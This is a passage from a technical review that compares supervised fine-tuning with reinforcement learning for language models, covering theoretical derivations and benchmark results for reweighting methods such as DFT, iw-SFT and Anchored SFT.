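Raising a probability from 0.02 to 0.04 adds 0.69 to its logarithm, and so does raising one from 0.4 to 0.8. Both changes therefore improve the SFT objective equally, but the second improves the plain RL objective 20 times as much, because it adds 0.4 to the expected reward instead of 0.02.

Full solutions are much rarer than this. If a model gives each token of a 500-token solution a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. RL with an exact-match reward would never sample it, but SFT can learn from it because someone has supplied it. The weight $1/\pi_\theta$ cancels the probability that would otherwise make the update vanish. This is why distillation can teach a model things it would never find by sampling.

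It also makes the talk of exploding gradients misleading. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the sampling probability cancels the weight on average, so the SFT gradient stays bounded with respect to the scores that softmax turns into token probabilities. If the correct next token has probability $p$, the SFT loss pushes its score up with strength $1-p$. That is 0.5 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.99 for $p = 0.01$, so making the token 50 times rarer only about doubles the push. The plain policy gradient pushes with strength $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 to 0.0099.

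SFT computes its gradient directly from the reference answer, so the weight doesn't add sampling noise. If the gradient were estimated by sampling from the model, the weight would make the estimate noisy. At a probability of 0.02, about 49 samples in 50 would contribute nothing and one would count 50 times. Unlikely tokens still get the largest updates in SFT, so a few odd tokens in the training data can have too much influence.

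The weight by itself also can't explain why SFT might generalise worse than RL. Pretraining uses the same loss, and therefore the same weight, but produces models that generalise widely. Any explanation also has to involve something that differs between pretraining and SFT, such as the amount and variety of data.

### The logarithm of the reward

One can also take the logarithm when any correct answer earns the reward. If $q$ is the model's success rate on a problem, plain RL maximises $q$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which instead maximises an approximation to $\log q$ that improves as the number of samples grows. The family of objectives that Davis and Recht describe includes $\log q$.

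*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out how this objective relates to pass@k:

$$\nabla \log q = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k$$

Plain RL keeps only the first term, pass@1. At a success rate of 0.02, the full sum is 50 times the first term, and terms with $k$ above 50 make up 36% of the sum. Maximising the logarithm therefore puts much more weight on coverage, which RL often fails to improve. But MaxRL still has to sample a correct answer before it can learn from one.

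SFT uses a stricter criterion for success, because only the reference answer counts. Suppose a model can solve a problem in three ways, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.02, and the reference answer is the third. Its success rate $q$ is 0.52, but its expected exact-match reward is only 0.02. SFT will make large updates on this problem, and it will tend to move probability away from the two more likely correct solutions as well as from the wrong answers. Because the reference answer is one of the correct ones, $\log \pi(y^*)$ cannot exceed $\log q$. SFT on correct answers therefore maximises a lower bound on the log success rate, though the bound can be loose.

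### A lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the RL objective and work towards SFT. Suppose the training answers came from a reference distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which might be a person or another model, and someone kept only the good ones. With the prompt again left out of the notation:

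$$\begin{aligned}
J(\theta) &= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, r(y)\right] \\
&\geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) r(y)\right] \\
&= s\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D^+}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + C
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses an importance weight to replace an average over the model's answers with one over the reference answers. This is exact only if the reference distribution gives some probability to every answer the trained model might write. The third line uses the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$, where $u$ is the importance weight. This step requires nonnegative rewards, because a negative reward would reverse the inequality. The last line assumes a reward of 1 for good answers and 0 for the rest. $D^+$ is the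 set of good answers, $s$ is the share of reference answers that are good, and $C$ collects the terms that don't depend on the model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on filtered data raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The only part of that bound that training can change is the average log-probability of the good answers, which SFT maximises.

How useful this is depends on how close the bound is to the real objective. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the two sides of the inequality are equal only when $u = 1$, so an answer adds to the gap unless the model and the reference distribution give it the same probability.

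| Importance weight $u$ | $1 + \log u$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.61 | 2.39 |

The bound is exact at the start if the model itself wrote the answers, and it loosens as training makes the good answers more likely. Both papers leave out $C$ when they state the result. Dropping it doesn't affect training, but it makes the inequality trivial, since an expected reward of 0 or more can't be less than an average log-probability, which is never positive.

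The bound is much less informative for distillation. If a teacher model gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, then $1 + \log u$ is about −202. A bound made of such numbers is useless when the reward can't fall below zero. In their language-model experiment, Qin and Springenberg used solutions written by Google's Gemini. They couldn't compute Gemini's probabilities, so they used the starting model as a stand-in for the reference distribution.

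### Where maximising the bound stops short

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the gap with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever gives 1 half the time. The reference policy picks each lever equally often, so removing the failures leaves twice as many right pulls as left pulls. SFT on these data produces a policy that pulls right two thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6. The best policy always pulls right and gets 1.

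Working out the bound for different policies shows why SFT stops there.

| Probability of pulling right | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (reference policy) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.667 (after SFT) | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 0.9 | 0.950 | 0.642 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 1 | −∞ |

Beyond two thirds, the expected reward keeps rising while the bound falls. The data contain some successful left pulls, and a policy that never pulls left would give those examples a probability of zero.

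The fixed dataset is a more basic cause of the shortfall than SFT's inability to learn from failures, which is Qin and Springenberg's explanation. Repeating the same procedure with fresh data approaches the optimum without training on any failures. Each round of sampling from the new policy, filtering and fine-tuning doubles the odds of pulling right, from 2:1 to 4:1, then 8:1. Qin and Springenberg's remedy, importance-weighted SFT, keeps the dataset but gives more weight to answers that become more likely as the model improves.

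Qin and Springenberg trace the bound to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and to reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal used to train robot controllers in 2007. That method fits a policy to past actions, weighting each action by its reward. SFT is the case where every kept example has the same weight. Qin and Springenberg also note that *DeepSeekMath* had already written SFT, PPO and GRPO as one update with different coefficients on $\nabla \log \pi$.

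### Supervised fine-tuning as learning a reward

The third derivation uses inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary RL is a way to find good behaviour for a given reward, but inverse RL works backwards from an expert's behaviour to a reward that would explain it.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, begin with a model that tries to match the expert's distribution of answers while paying a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. They show that this is equivalent to a search over reward functions. With their choice of distance between distributions, the search is for the reward that maximises

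$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{expert}}[r(x,y)] - V_r(x), \qquad V_r(x) = \max_\pi \left\{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right\}$$

The first term is high when the expert's answers get high rewards. The second subtracts the best score any policy could achieve, so giving every answer a high reward doesn't help.

The best policy for a given reward is the reweighted reference model from the discussion of KL penalties, $\pi_r = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and the best score is $V_r = \beta \log Z$. Taking logarithms gives

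$$r(x,y) - V_r(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Substituting this into the search objective turns it into

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{expert}}\left[\log \pi_r(y \mid x)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{expert}}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The second term doesn't depend on the model being trained, and the first is the SFT objective multiplied by a constant. On this reading, SFT jointly finds a reward that explains the expert's answers and the best policy for that reward.

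The derivation depends on measuring distance by total variation, which Wang and colleagues chose because a function in the general formula then reduces to the identity. Strictly, this holds only for rewards between −1/2 and 1/2, but the reward here is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, which can take any value. They also assume an initial reward for which the starting model is already optimal. They point out that the KL penalty becomes a constant, so nothing in the SFT loss keeps the model near its base, and they suggest a smaller learning rate to compensate.

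Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, reach a similar result one token at a time. They use inverse Q-learning, in which $Q$ estimates the total future reward from choosing a given token and continuing well. The value of a partial answer $s$ is $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the policy chooses token $a$ with log-probability $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The method infers a reward of $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})$ for each of the expert's tokens, adds these up, and subtracts the value of the prompt:

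$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\right] - V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The first equality only regroups the $V$ terms, using the fact that a finished answer has a future value of zero. The right-hand side is the SFT objective. The result holds only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones and there is no extra penalty on the reward function.

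Li and colleagues compute the reward by subtracting the log-probabilities of a half-trained version of the model from those of the finished one. In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. When they changed 1.2 to 2.2 in the solution, the reward dropped at the wrong digit. They also prove that, near the ideal solution, an error in the policy leads to a limited error in the reward. That proof assumes a strongly convex penalty on rewards, while the link to SFT assumes no extra penalty, so it isn't clear that both results apply to the same training objective.

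Any distribution over answers, even an untrained network's, is the best policy for some reward, since one can always set $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. An implicit reward therefore always exists after SFT, but only experiments can show whether it measures anything useful, such as correctness.

### From reinforcement learning back to supervised fine-tuning

The connection is tighter in the other direction. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, wrong answers contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so

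$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = q\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid r(y) = 1\right]$$

The policy gradient equals the success rate times the SFT update on the model's own correct answers. If two of eight answers are right, the policy gradient adds their gradients and divides by eight, while SFT on the two right answers adds the same gradients and divides by two. The SFT update is four times as large and has the same direction. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves this for the case where users keep a model's valid solutions and fine-tune its successor on them. It also shows that valid solutions from other sources add importance-weighted terms to the update.

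How the trainer collects the answers determines the objective. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly six times in eight and another once in eight. SFT on all seven correct answers weights the problems 6 to 1, as the policy gradient does. SFT on one correct answer per problem weights them equally. This comes closer to maximising $\log q$, the logarithm of the success rate, because the average gradient over a problem's correct answers estimates the gradient of $\log q$, as *RL2ML* (2026) explains.

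Unlike the first derivation, this identity compares two procedures that a trainer could run. It is exact only while the answers are sampled from the current model, so the two procedures start to diverge if SFT continues on the same data.

### Whether "special case" is the right phrase

One method is normally a special case of another if you can get it by fixing some of the other's free choices. The main free choice in RL is the reward function, so for SFT to be a special case of RL, some fixed reward should turn the RL objective into the SFT objective.

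No fixed reward has an expected value equal to the log-probability that SFT maximises, because expected reward is a sum of answer probabilities weighted by their rewards, and the logarithm of a probability is not such a sum. The first derivation instead uses a weighted reward, $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]/\pi_\theta$, that changes whenever the model does. Its expected value is always 1 (0.02 × 50 at a probability of 0.02, and 0.5 × 2 at 0.5), which leaves an optimiser nothing to improve. The derivation works only if one treats the weight $1/\pi_\theta$ as a constant while taking the gradient and recalculates it after each update. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* also notes that the identity matches the SFT gradient but isn't the derivative of an expected reward.

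*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) finds the same dependence in a model of self-correction, where one policy writes attempts and another makes decisions such as when to stop. The value that SFT implicitly assigns to each policy's choices depends on the other policy's probabilities.

However, a strict rule against weights that depend on the policy would also exclude GRPO, which divides by a standard deviation that changes with the success rate. Davis and Recht showed that GRPO doesn't maximise expected reward either. So anyone who counts GRPO as RL can't reject the equivalence on this ground alone.

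A stronger objection is that SFT never samples from the model. The first derivation averages over the model's own answers, but it gives every answer except the reference one a weight of zero. Applying the identity one token at a time doesn't help much. The average then covers the model's possible next tokens, but the text before them still comes from the reference answer. The model therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes during SFT, whereas it routinely does in RL.

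The rewriting is also too broad, because nothing in it is specific to fine-tuning. If the reference answer is the next word of a web page, pretraining becomes RL with a reward for guessing that word. If it is the label "cat", training an image classifier becomes RL too. In this sense, all maximum-likelihood training, which raises the probability of given examples, is RL. The base model would then itself be a product of RL, and it would make little sense to ask whether RL is limited by the base model.

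SFT and RL also differ in how they treat wrong answers. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert agrees that the two updates share their core term, and calls SFT on curated answers the "all-positive" special case. But RL also specifically lowers the probability of answers that score below the baseline, which he says SFT "structurally cannot do". SFT does lower the probability of other answers, because probabilities sum to 1, but it does so without any information about which of them are wrong.

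This matters less when the model writes its own training answers. The average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over all of a model's answers is zero, so the average gradient for wrong answers points in the opposite direction from the average for right ones. Lowering the probability of wrong answers to a problem therefore has the same expected effect, apart from its size, as raising that of right ones. Wrong answers still help because they make the gradient estimate from a small group of answers less noisy.

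Training on wrong answers from another source can make a model collapse, because their log-probability can be lowered without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing these answers avoids the collapse but keeps the model closer to the distribution its data came from. That limits how far the model can improve before training requires newly sampled answers.

The same paper gives a version of the claim that is literally true. Reward-weighted training on a fixed dataset becomes ordinary SFT when every reward is 1 and the data is drawn independently of the model. SFT is therefore a special case of reward-weighted regression, which RL researchers have used for decades. But SFT lacks the part of RL that matters most for the first claim, in which the model tries its own answers and learns which ones work.

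### The case for the rewriting as a lens

Wu and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They write that the RL description "serves solely as a theoretical lens", and the method they derive from it is ordinary SFT with one line of code changed. On this view, the equivalence is valuable because it helps people find improvements they might otherwise have missed. Lambert likewise says that the shared algebra is real and that it led to several new methods.

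Each derivation suggests a change to training. Removing the weight $1/\pi_\theta$ from the rewritten gradient leads to Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). Tightening the lower bound leads to importance-weighted SFT. The implicit reward can be extracted and used for further RL.

If these methods work, that is a good reason to use them but weak evidence for the theory behind them. DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the model's probability for that token. Wu and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't rely on RL. Examples with very low probability under the model may be noise, so giving them less weight can help.

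For a single token, removing the weight leaves the gradient of $\pi$ instead of $\log \pi$, which is the plain policy gradient with an exact-match reward. If the target token has a probability of 0.02, DFT makes its update 50 times smaller than in ordinary SFT. This helps when the token is a mistake or an arbitrary choice of wording, but when the token is part of a fact the model doesn't know, DFT removes most of the signal that would teach it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend ordinary SFT for teaching new facts.

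## Fine-tuning methods built on the equivalence, and their results

If viewing SFT as a form of RL is informative, methods derived from that view should work, and for the reasons it implies. The best known of these methods is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), in which Wu and colleagues multiply each token's loss by the token's probability to cancel the weight $1/\pi_\theta$. DFT often helps a lot in mathematics, but several experiments suggest that the reason has little to do with RL.

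### Whole answers and single tokens

The derivation behind DFT treats a complete answer as a single action. Cancelling the weight for the complete answer leaves the gradient $-\nabla \pi_\theta(y^*)$, which gives exactly the policy-gradient update for an exact-match reward. But long answers are so improbable that these updates almost vanish. Wu and colleagues therefore make the correction for each token separately, which gives

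$$-\sum_t \nabla \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t})$$

This version maximises the sum of the token probabilities, while the whole-answer version maximises their product. The sum is the average number of tokens the model would guess correctly if it guessed each one after seeing the reference answer up to that point.

The difference matters even for a two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. In the product, a small increase in the less likely token's probability counts nine times as much as the same increase in the more likely token's probability. Ordinary SFT has the same nine-to-one ratio, because its gradient for a single answer points in the same direction as the product's. In the sum, both increases count equally.

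Wu and colleagues compared the two versions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which averaged 15.92% on five mathematics tests before training. The whole-answer version, which exactly matches the RL derivation, left the average almost unchanged at 15.75%, while the token version raised it to 31.58%.

The token version is a form of sharpening. Suppose that at similar points in the training data, three quarters of the solutions continue with "So" and a quarter with "Thus". SFT trains the model to copy those proportions. If the model writes "So" with probability $p$, the DFT objective is $0.75p + 0.25(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$. DFT therefore pushes the model towards always writing "So". Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that DFT moved tokens towards both very high and very low probabilities. The tokens it made least likely were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let".

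### Results in mathematics

The main experiment trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection ranging from school exercises to olympiad problems. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the five tests, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
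| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

SFT is a weak baseline in these experiments. It lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on OlympiadBench from 15.88% to 12.63%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 6.68% to 2.48%. With better training solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1, the 1.5B model scored 29.16% after SFT and 38.19% after DFT, so DFT's lead shrank from 13.6 points to 9.0.

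The sampling temperature may also have favoured DFT. Wu and colleagues tested at temperature 1.0, where a model with a less concentrated distribution more often produces an unlikely token that spoils its answer. Gan and colleagues later trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same amount of NuminaMath data. Their DFT model scored 64.4% on MATH, close to Wu and colleagues' 64.9% on MATH500. But their SFT model scored 60.7%, compared with 43.8% in Wu and colleagues' tests, and their untrained model also scored about 15 points higher than Wu and colleagues' did. A lower temperature would have this effect, although the two sets of test problems aren't identical.

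In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct solutions. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions and kept the roughly 140,000 that were correct. SFT on these answers averaged 23.97% and DFT averaged 35.43%, compared with 32.00% for GRPO. DFT did better with the model's own solutions than with NuminaMath's, which suggests that most of its gain comes from making the model more reliable at what it can already do rather than from new material in the examples.

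### Tests on familiar and unfamiliar material

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) directly tested in *Beyond Log Likelihood* whether down-weighting unlikely tokens helps on familiar material and hurts on unfamiliar material. They compared ordinary SFT with a loss of $-p$ per token, which has the same gradient as DFT, and measured familiarity by the average probability a model gave to the training tokens.

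The unfamiliar task was a set of puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Scores are percentages, and those for mathematics and medicine are averages over several tests.

| Task and model | Average token probability | Before training | SFT | DFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
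| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

DFT gives such unlikely tokens very little weight, which would explain why the model learned nothing useful from the puzzles. Training even made its answers less similar to the correct ones. DFT did better on programming, while SFT did better on instruction data in languages with little training text. In mathematics, DFT's advantage grew as model size rose from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

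Wu and colleagues themselves found the same weakness on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62% but DFT lowered it to 30.14%. *InfoSFT* (2026) also warns that DFT may give too little weight to the examples that are most informative about a new behaviour.

Li and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that kept the ordinary SFT loss but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this scored 32.04%, against 32.75% for the DFT loss and 17.00% for ordinary SFT. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it beat the DFT loss, 38.16% to 36.51%. Training the smaller model only on the 10% of tokens to which it already gave the highest probability also worked better than SFT on all of them. The model could already predict almost all of those tokens, so this again looks like sharpening.

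### Importance-weighted SFT

Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), the method that Qin and Springenberg propose, tightens their lower bound on expected reward by giving each good answer a weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D^+}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The trainer can choose the distribution $q$. If $q$ is the current model, held constant during each update, the weight is the usual importance weight and the gradient is the true policy gradient. In principle, this makes iw-SFT the closest of these methods to RL. But the weights vary enormously for long answers. If training makes each token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely, the answer's weight rises to about 145. Qin and Springenberg therefore limit how extreme the weights can become, which makes the bound somewhat looser.

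Qin and Springenberg's headline result is 66.7% on AIME 2024 for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples. In the model's documentation, they compare it with s1.1, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained with ordinary SFT on 1,000 examples. The s1.1 model scored 56.7%, which is three problems fewer out of 30. The results across all four benchmarks don't show a general advantage for either model. On the first AIME paper of 2025, s1.1 was ahead by 60.0% to 53.3%, or one problem out of 15. It was also slightly ahead on MATH500, by 95.4% to 94.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was slightly behind, by 63.6% to 64.1%.

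Wu and colleagues tested iw-SFT on their own five models, training for one epoch. It beat ordinary SFT on four of them, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where it scored 30.28% and SFT scored 18.01%. DFT did better than iw-SFT on every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where iw-SFT scored 39.60% and DFT scored 37.15%.

### Limiting how far the model moves

DFT can feed on itself. A token with a probability of 0.8 gets eight times the weight of one at 0.1, and training makes it more likely still, which raises its weight again. Updates then concentrate on a shrinking part of the data. Zhu, Su and colleagues measured this drift in medical training, where the divergence from the starting model grew far more under DFT than under their alternative, Anchored SFT. That method adds a KL term to the DFT loss:

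$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

They used $\lambda = 0.05$. The penalty takes the base and trained models in the reverse of the usual RL order. It averages over the base model's predictions, so it is large when the trained model assigns low probability to tokens that the base model assigned high probability.

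The table gives average accuracy for LLaMA-2-7B on three medical multiple-choice tests, in per cent. The model scored 31.4% before training.

| Training examples | SFT | SFT with a KL term | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| 30,000 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 33.1 | 42.0 |
| 100,000 | 35.7 | 31.9 | 38.1 | 40.0 |

With 10,000 examples, DFT made the model worse than it was before training, while Anchored SFT made it much better. Adding the KL term to ordinary SFT did not help, so the benefit comes from combining it with DFT. Anchored SFT did best with the smaller datasets, which suggests that it did not work mainly by teaching medical facts, since more examples should then have helped. In mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B, DFT and Anchored SFT scored within a point of each other at the two smaller dataset sizes, but with 100,000 examples Anchored SFT scored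 30.5% and DFT 26.0%.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, instead borrowed clipping from PPO. Let $r_t$ be the ratio of a reference token's probability under the current model to its probability under a recent copy. Their loss, Proximal SFT, stops raising a token's probability once $r_t$ passes $1 + \epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 0.28$ in the main runs, until the trainer refreshes the copy. Right after a refresh, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the same as in SFT. The method therefore limits the speed of learning, but an unlikely token can still become likely. At 28% per refresh, its probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 16 refreshes.

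On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Proximal SFT averaged 47.0% on six mathematics tests, slightly below SFT's 48.0%. On seven tests outside mathematics, it averaged 61.3% against SFT's 57.9%, but nearly 80% of that lead came from one instruction-following test. It was also a better starting point for RL, with a mathematics score of 53.3% after RL, against 52.4% for the model that began with SFT. The method came from viewing SFT as a policy gradient with a constant advantage of 1, but Zhu, Xie and colleagues write that it "is not a policy-gradient RL method" and that the clipping acts mainly as a regulariser.

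### Adding the model's own answers

The methods so far reweight a fixed set of answers. Group Fine-Tuning (GFT), which Gan and colleagues introduced in April 2026, also changes where the answers come from. For each problem, it uses eight answers: one reference solution, three from a larger teacher model and four that the model samples itself. It scores them and computes advantages as GRPO does. If a token's probability is below a threshold, GFT multiplies that token's update by the probability, as DFT does. It leaves the updates for other tokens unchanged.

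In a test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training on a mix of outside solutions and the model's own answers worked better than training on either alone. The model averaged 45.6% on three mathematics tests when trained on groups of two outside solutions and six of its own answers, compared with 30.8% when the groups contained only its own answers and 24.8% when they contained only outside solutions. A likely reason is that mixed groups are less often all correct or all incorrect.

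Gan and colleagues also compared GFT with the earlier methods. The table shows average percentage scores on six of their mathematics tests. GFT and GRPO used 10,000 problems with eight answers each, and the other methods used 100,000 examples.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | DFT | Anchored SFT | Proximal SFT | GRPO | GFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 54.9 |
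| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 53.6 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 36.6 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 36.7 | 40.4 | 37.8 | 41.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.0 | 34.4 | 32.4 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 40.4 |

DFT beat SFT by about three points on the two Qwen models and by less than one on DeepSeekMath. On the LLaMA model, DFT did worse than SFT and 3.6 points worse than no fine-tuning. Anchored SFT did worse than SFT on three of the four models here, though it had beaten SFT in every comparison its designers ran.

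GFT has the highest average for every model, though its designers ran these tests themselves. They also say that it produces more varied answers than GRPO, based on scores labelled pass@128 and pass@256. Those labels can't be right, because pass@k can't fall as attempts are added, yet the untrained model scores 9.71% on Minerva at 128 attempts and 9.25% at 256, both below its ordinary accuracy of 10.51%. The figures are probably average accuracies, which don't measure variety.

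*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, September 2026) introduces OSW-FT, which trains on the reference solutions and uses the model's own answers only to set the weights. A correct reference answer has a reward of 1, and the model's average reward on the problem is its success rate $\hat p$, so the reference answer's advantage is $1 - \hat p$. The trainer estimates $\hat p$ by sampling two answers to each problem, then multiplies the SFT loss by $1 - \hat p$. The weight is 1 if both answers are wrong, 0.5 if one is right, and 0 if both are right.

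They trained three Qwen3 base models on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent.

| Model size | Before training | SFT | OSW-FT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 36.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 56.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| 4 billion | 69.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 71.4 |

To check whether the benefit came only from smaller updates, Wen and colleagues trained the smallest model with random weights that had the same average as the real ones. It scored 21.4% on MATH-500, against 24.0% with the real weights and four samples per problem. On GPQA-Diamond it scored 15.2% with random weights and 20.7% with the real ones. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the gap may reflect how often the model gave a readable answer.

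### What the gains are evidence for

DFT's advantage over SFT depends on which tokens it gives less weight, not just on making smaller updates overall. Wu and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0002, and DFT beat SFT at all of them. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* explains why no simple rule for reweighting tokens works everywhere. Training on an unlikely reference token may correct a real mistake or overwrite something useful that the model learned in pretraining, and the token's probability alone isn't enough to tell which.

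None of these methods requires RL. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) writes SFT, DFT and several alternatives as the same loss with different token weights. One alternative uses focal loss, which comes from image recognition and, unlike DFT, gives more weight to unlikely tokens. The paper's own method, TrimSFT, gives the most weight to tokens of medium difficulty. *PriFT* (2026) lists further rules based on how uncertain the model is. A simple cut-off at 0.2 matches DFT in mathematics without using a policy gradient, so DFT's success there doesn't confirm that the policy gradient is the reason.

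Interpreting supervised fine-tuning as RL has also led to methods that weight training data differently. DFT gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, while OSW-FT gives more weight to problems the model fails. These methods don't contradict each other, because one weights tokens and the other weights problems. But since the RL interpretation can justify either kind of weighting, it yields few firm predictions about which will work.

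The equivalence does get one important prediction right, that an SFT method that imitates the policy gradient should be poor at teaching anything unfamiliar, as DFT was on the letter puzzles.

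## Whether supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change models differently

Yue and colleagues tested a distilled model that beat its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation is SFT on a stronger model's answers, so this result is hard to reconcile with the two claims that SFT is a form of RL and that RL can't take a model beyond its base.

The limit on RL most likely comes from who writes the training answers, not from the loss. If RL rewarded a model for matching a teacher's long solution, the model would almost never sample that solution, whereas SFT can learn from it because someone supplies the text.

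Text is only one form that outside help can take.

| Method | Who writes the answers | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A stronger model | The whole text |
| On-policy distillation | The model in training | A score for each token |
| RLVR | The model in training | A right-or-wrong mark for each answer |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | The model in training | The same mark, used to discard wrong answers |

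If this explanation is right, RLVR should have similar effects to SFT on a model's own correct answers, and distillation should have different effects from both.

### Fewer solutions after RL, more after distillation

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, counted how many different solutions models produce. They compared base models, RL-trained models, distilled models, and distilled models later trained with RL, at sizes of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model gave 256 answers to every problem from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. They grouped answers with similar text and counted the groups of correct and wrong answers separately.

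RL sharply reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, whether it started from a base model or a distilled one. It also reduced the number of distinct correct solutions, which is consistent with the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found. Distillation increased the number of distinct correct solutions but kept most of the wrong ones.

Some of this follows from higher accuracy alone. If RL raises a model's accuracy from 20% to 60%, about 102 of its 256 answers will be wrong instead of 205, so the wrong answers will usually fall into fewer groups. The drop in distinct correct solutions is more informative because it happened even though RL makes correct answers more common.

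Matsutani and colleagues also split the answers into sentences and grouped them into 2,000 clusters by meaning. Every model used some clusters much more than others. The drop in frequency from the most-used cluster to the least-used was about 2.5 times as steep after RL as before it, and about a third as steep after distillation. RL therefore concentrated the reasoning in fewer kinds of step, while distillation spread it over more.

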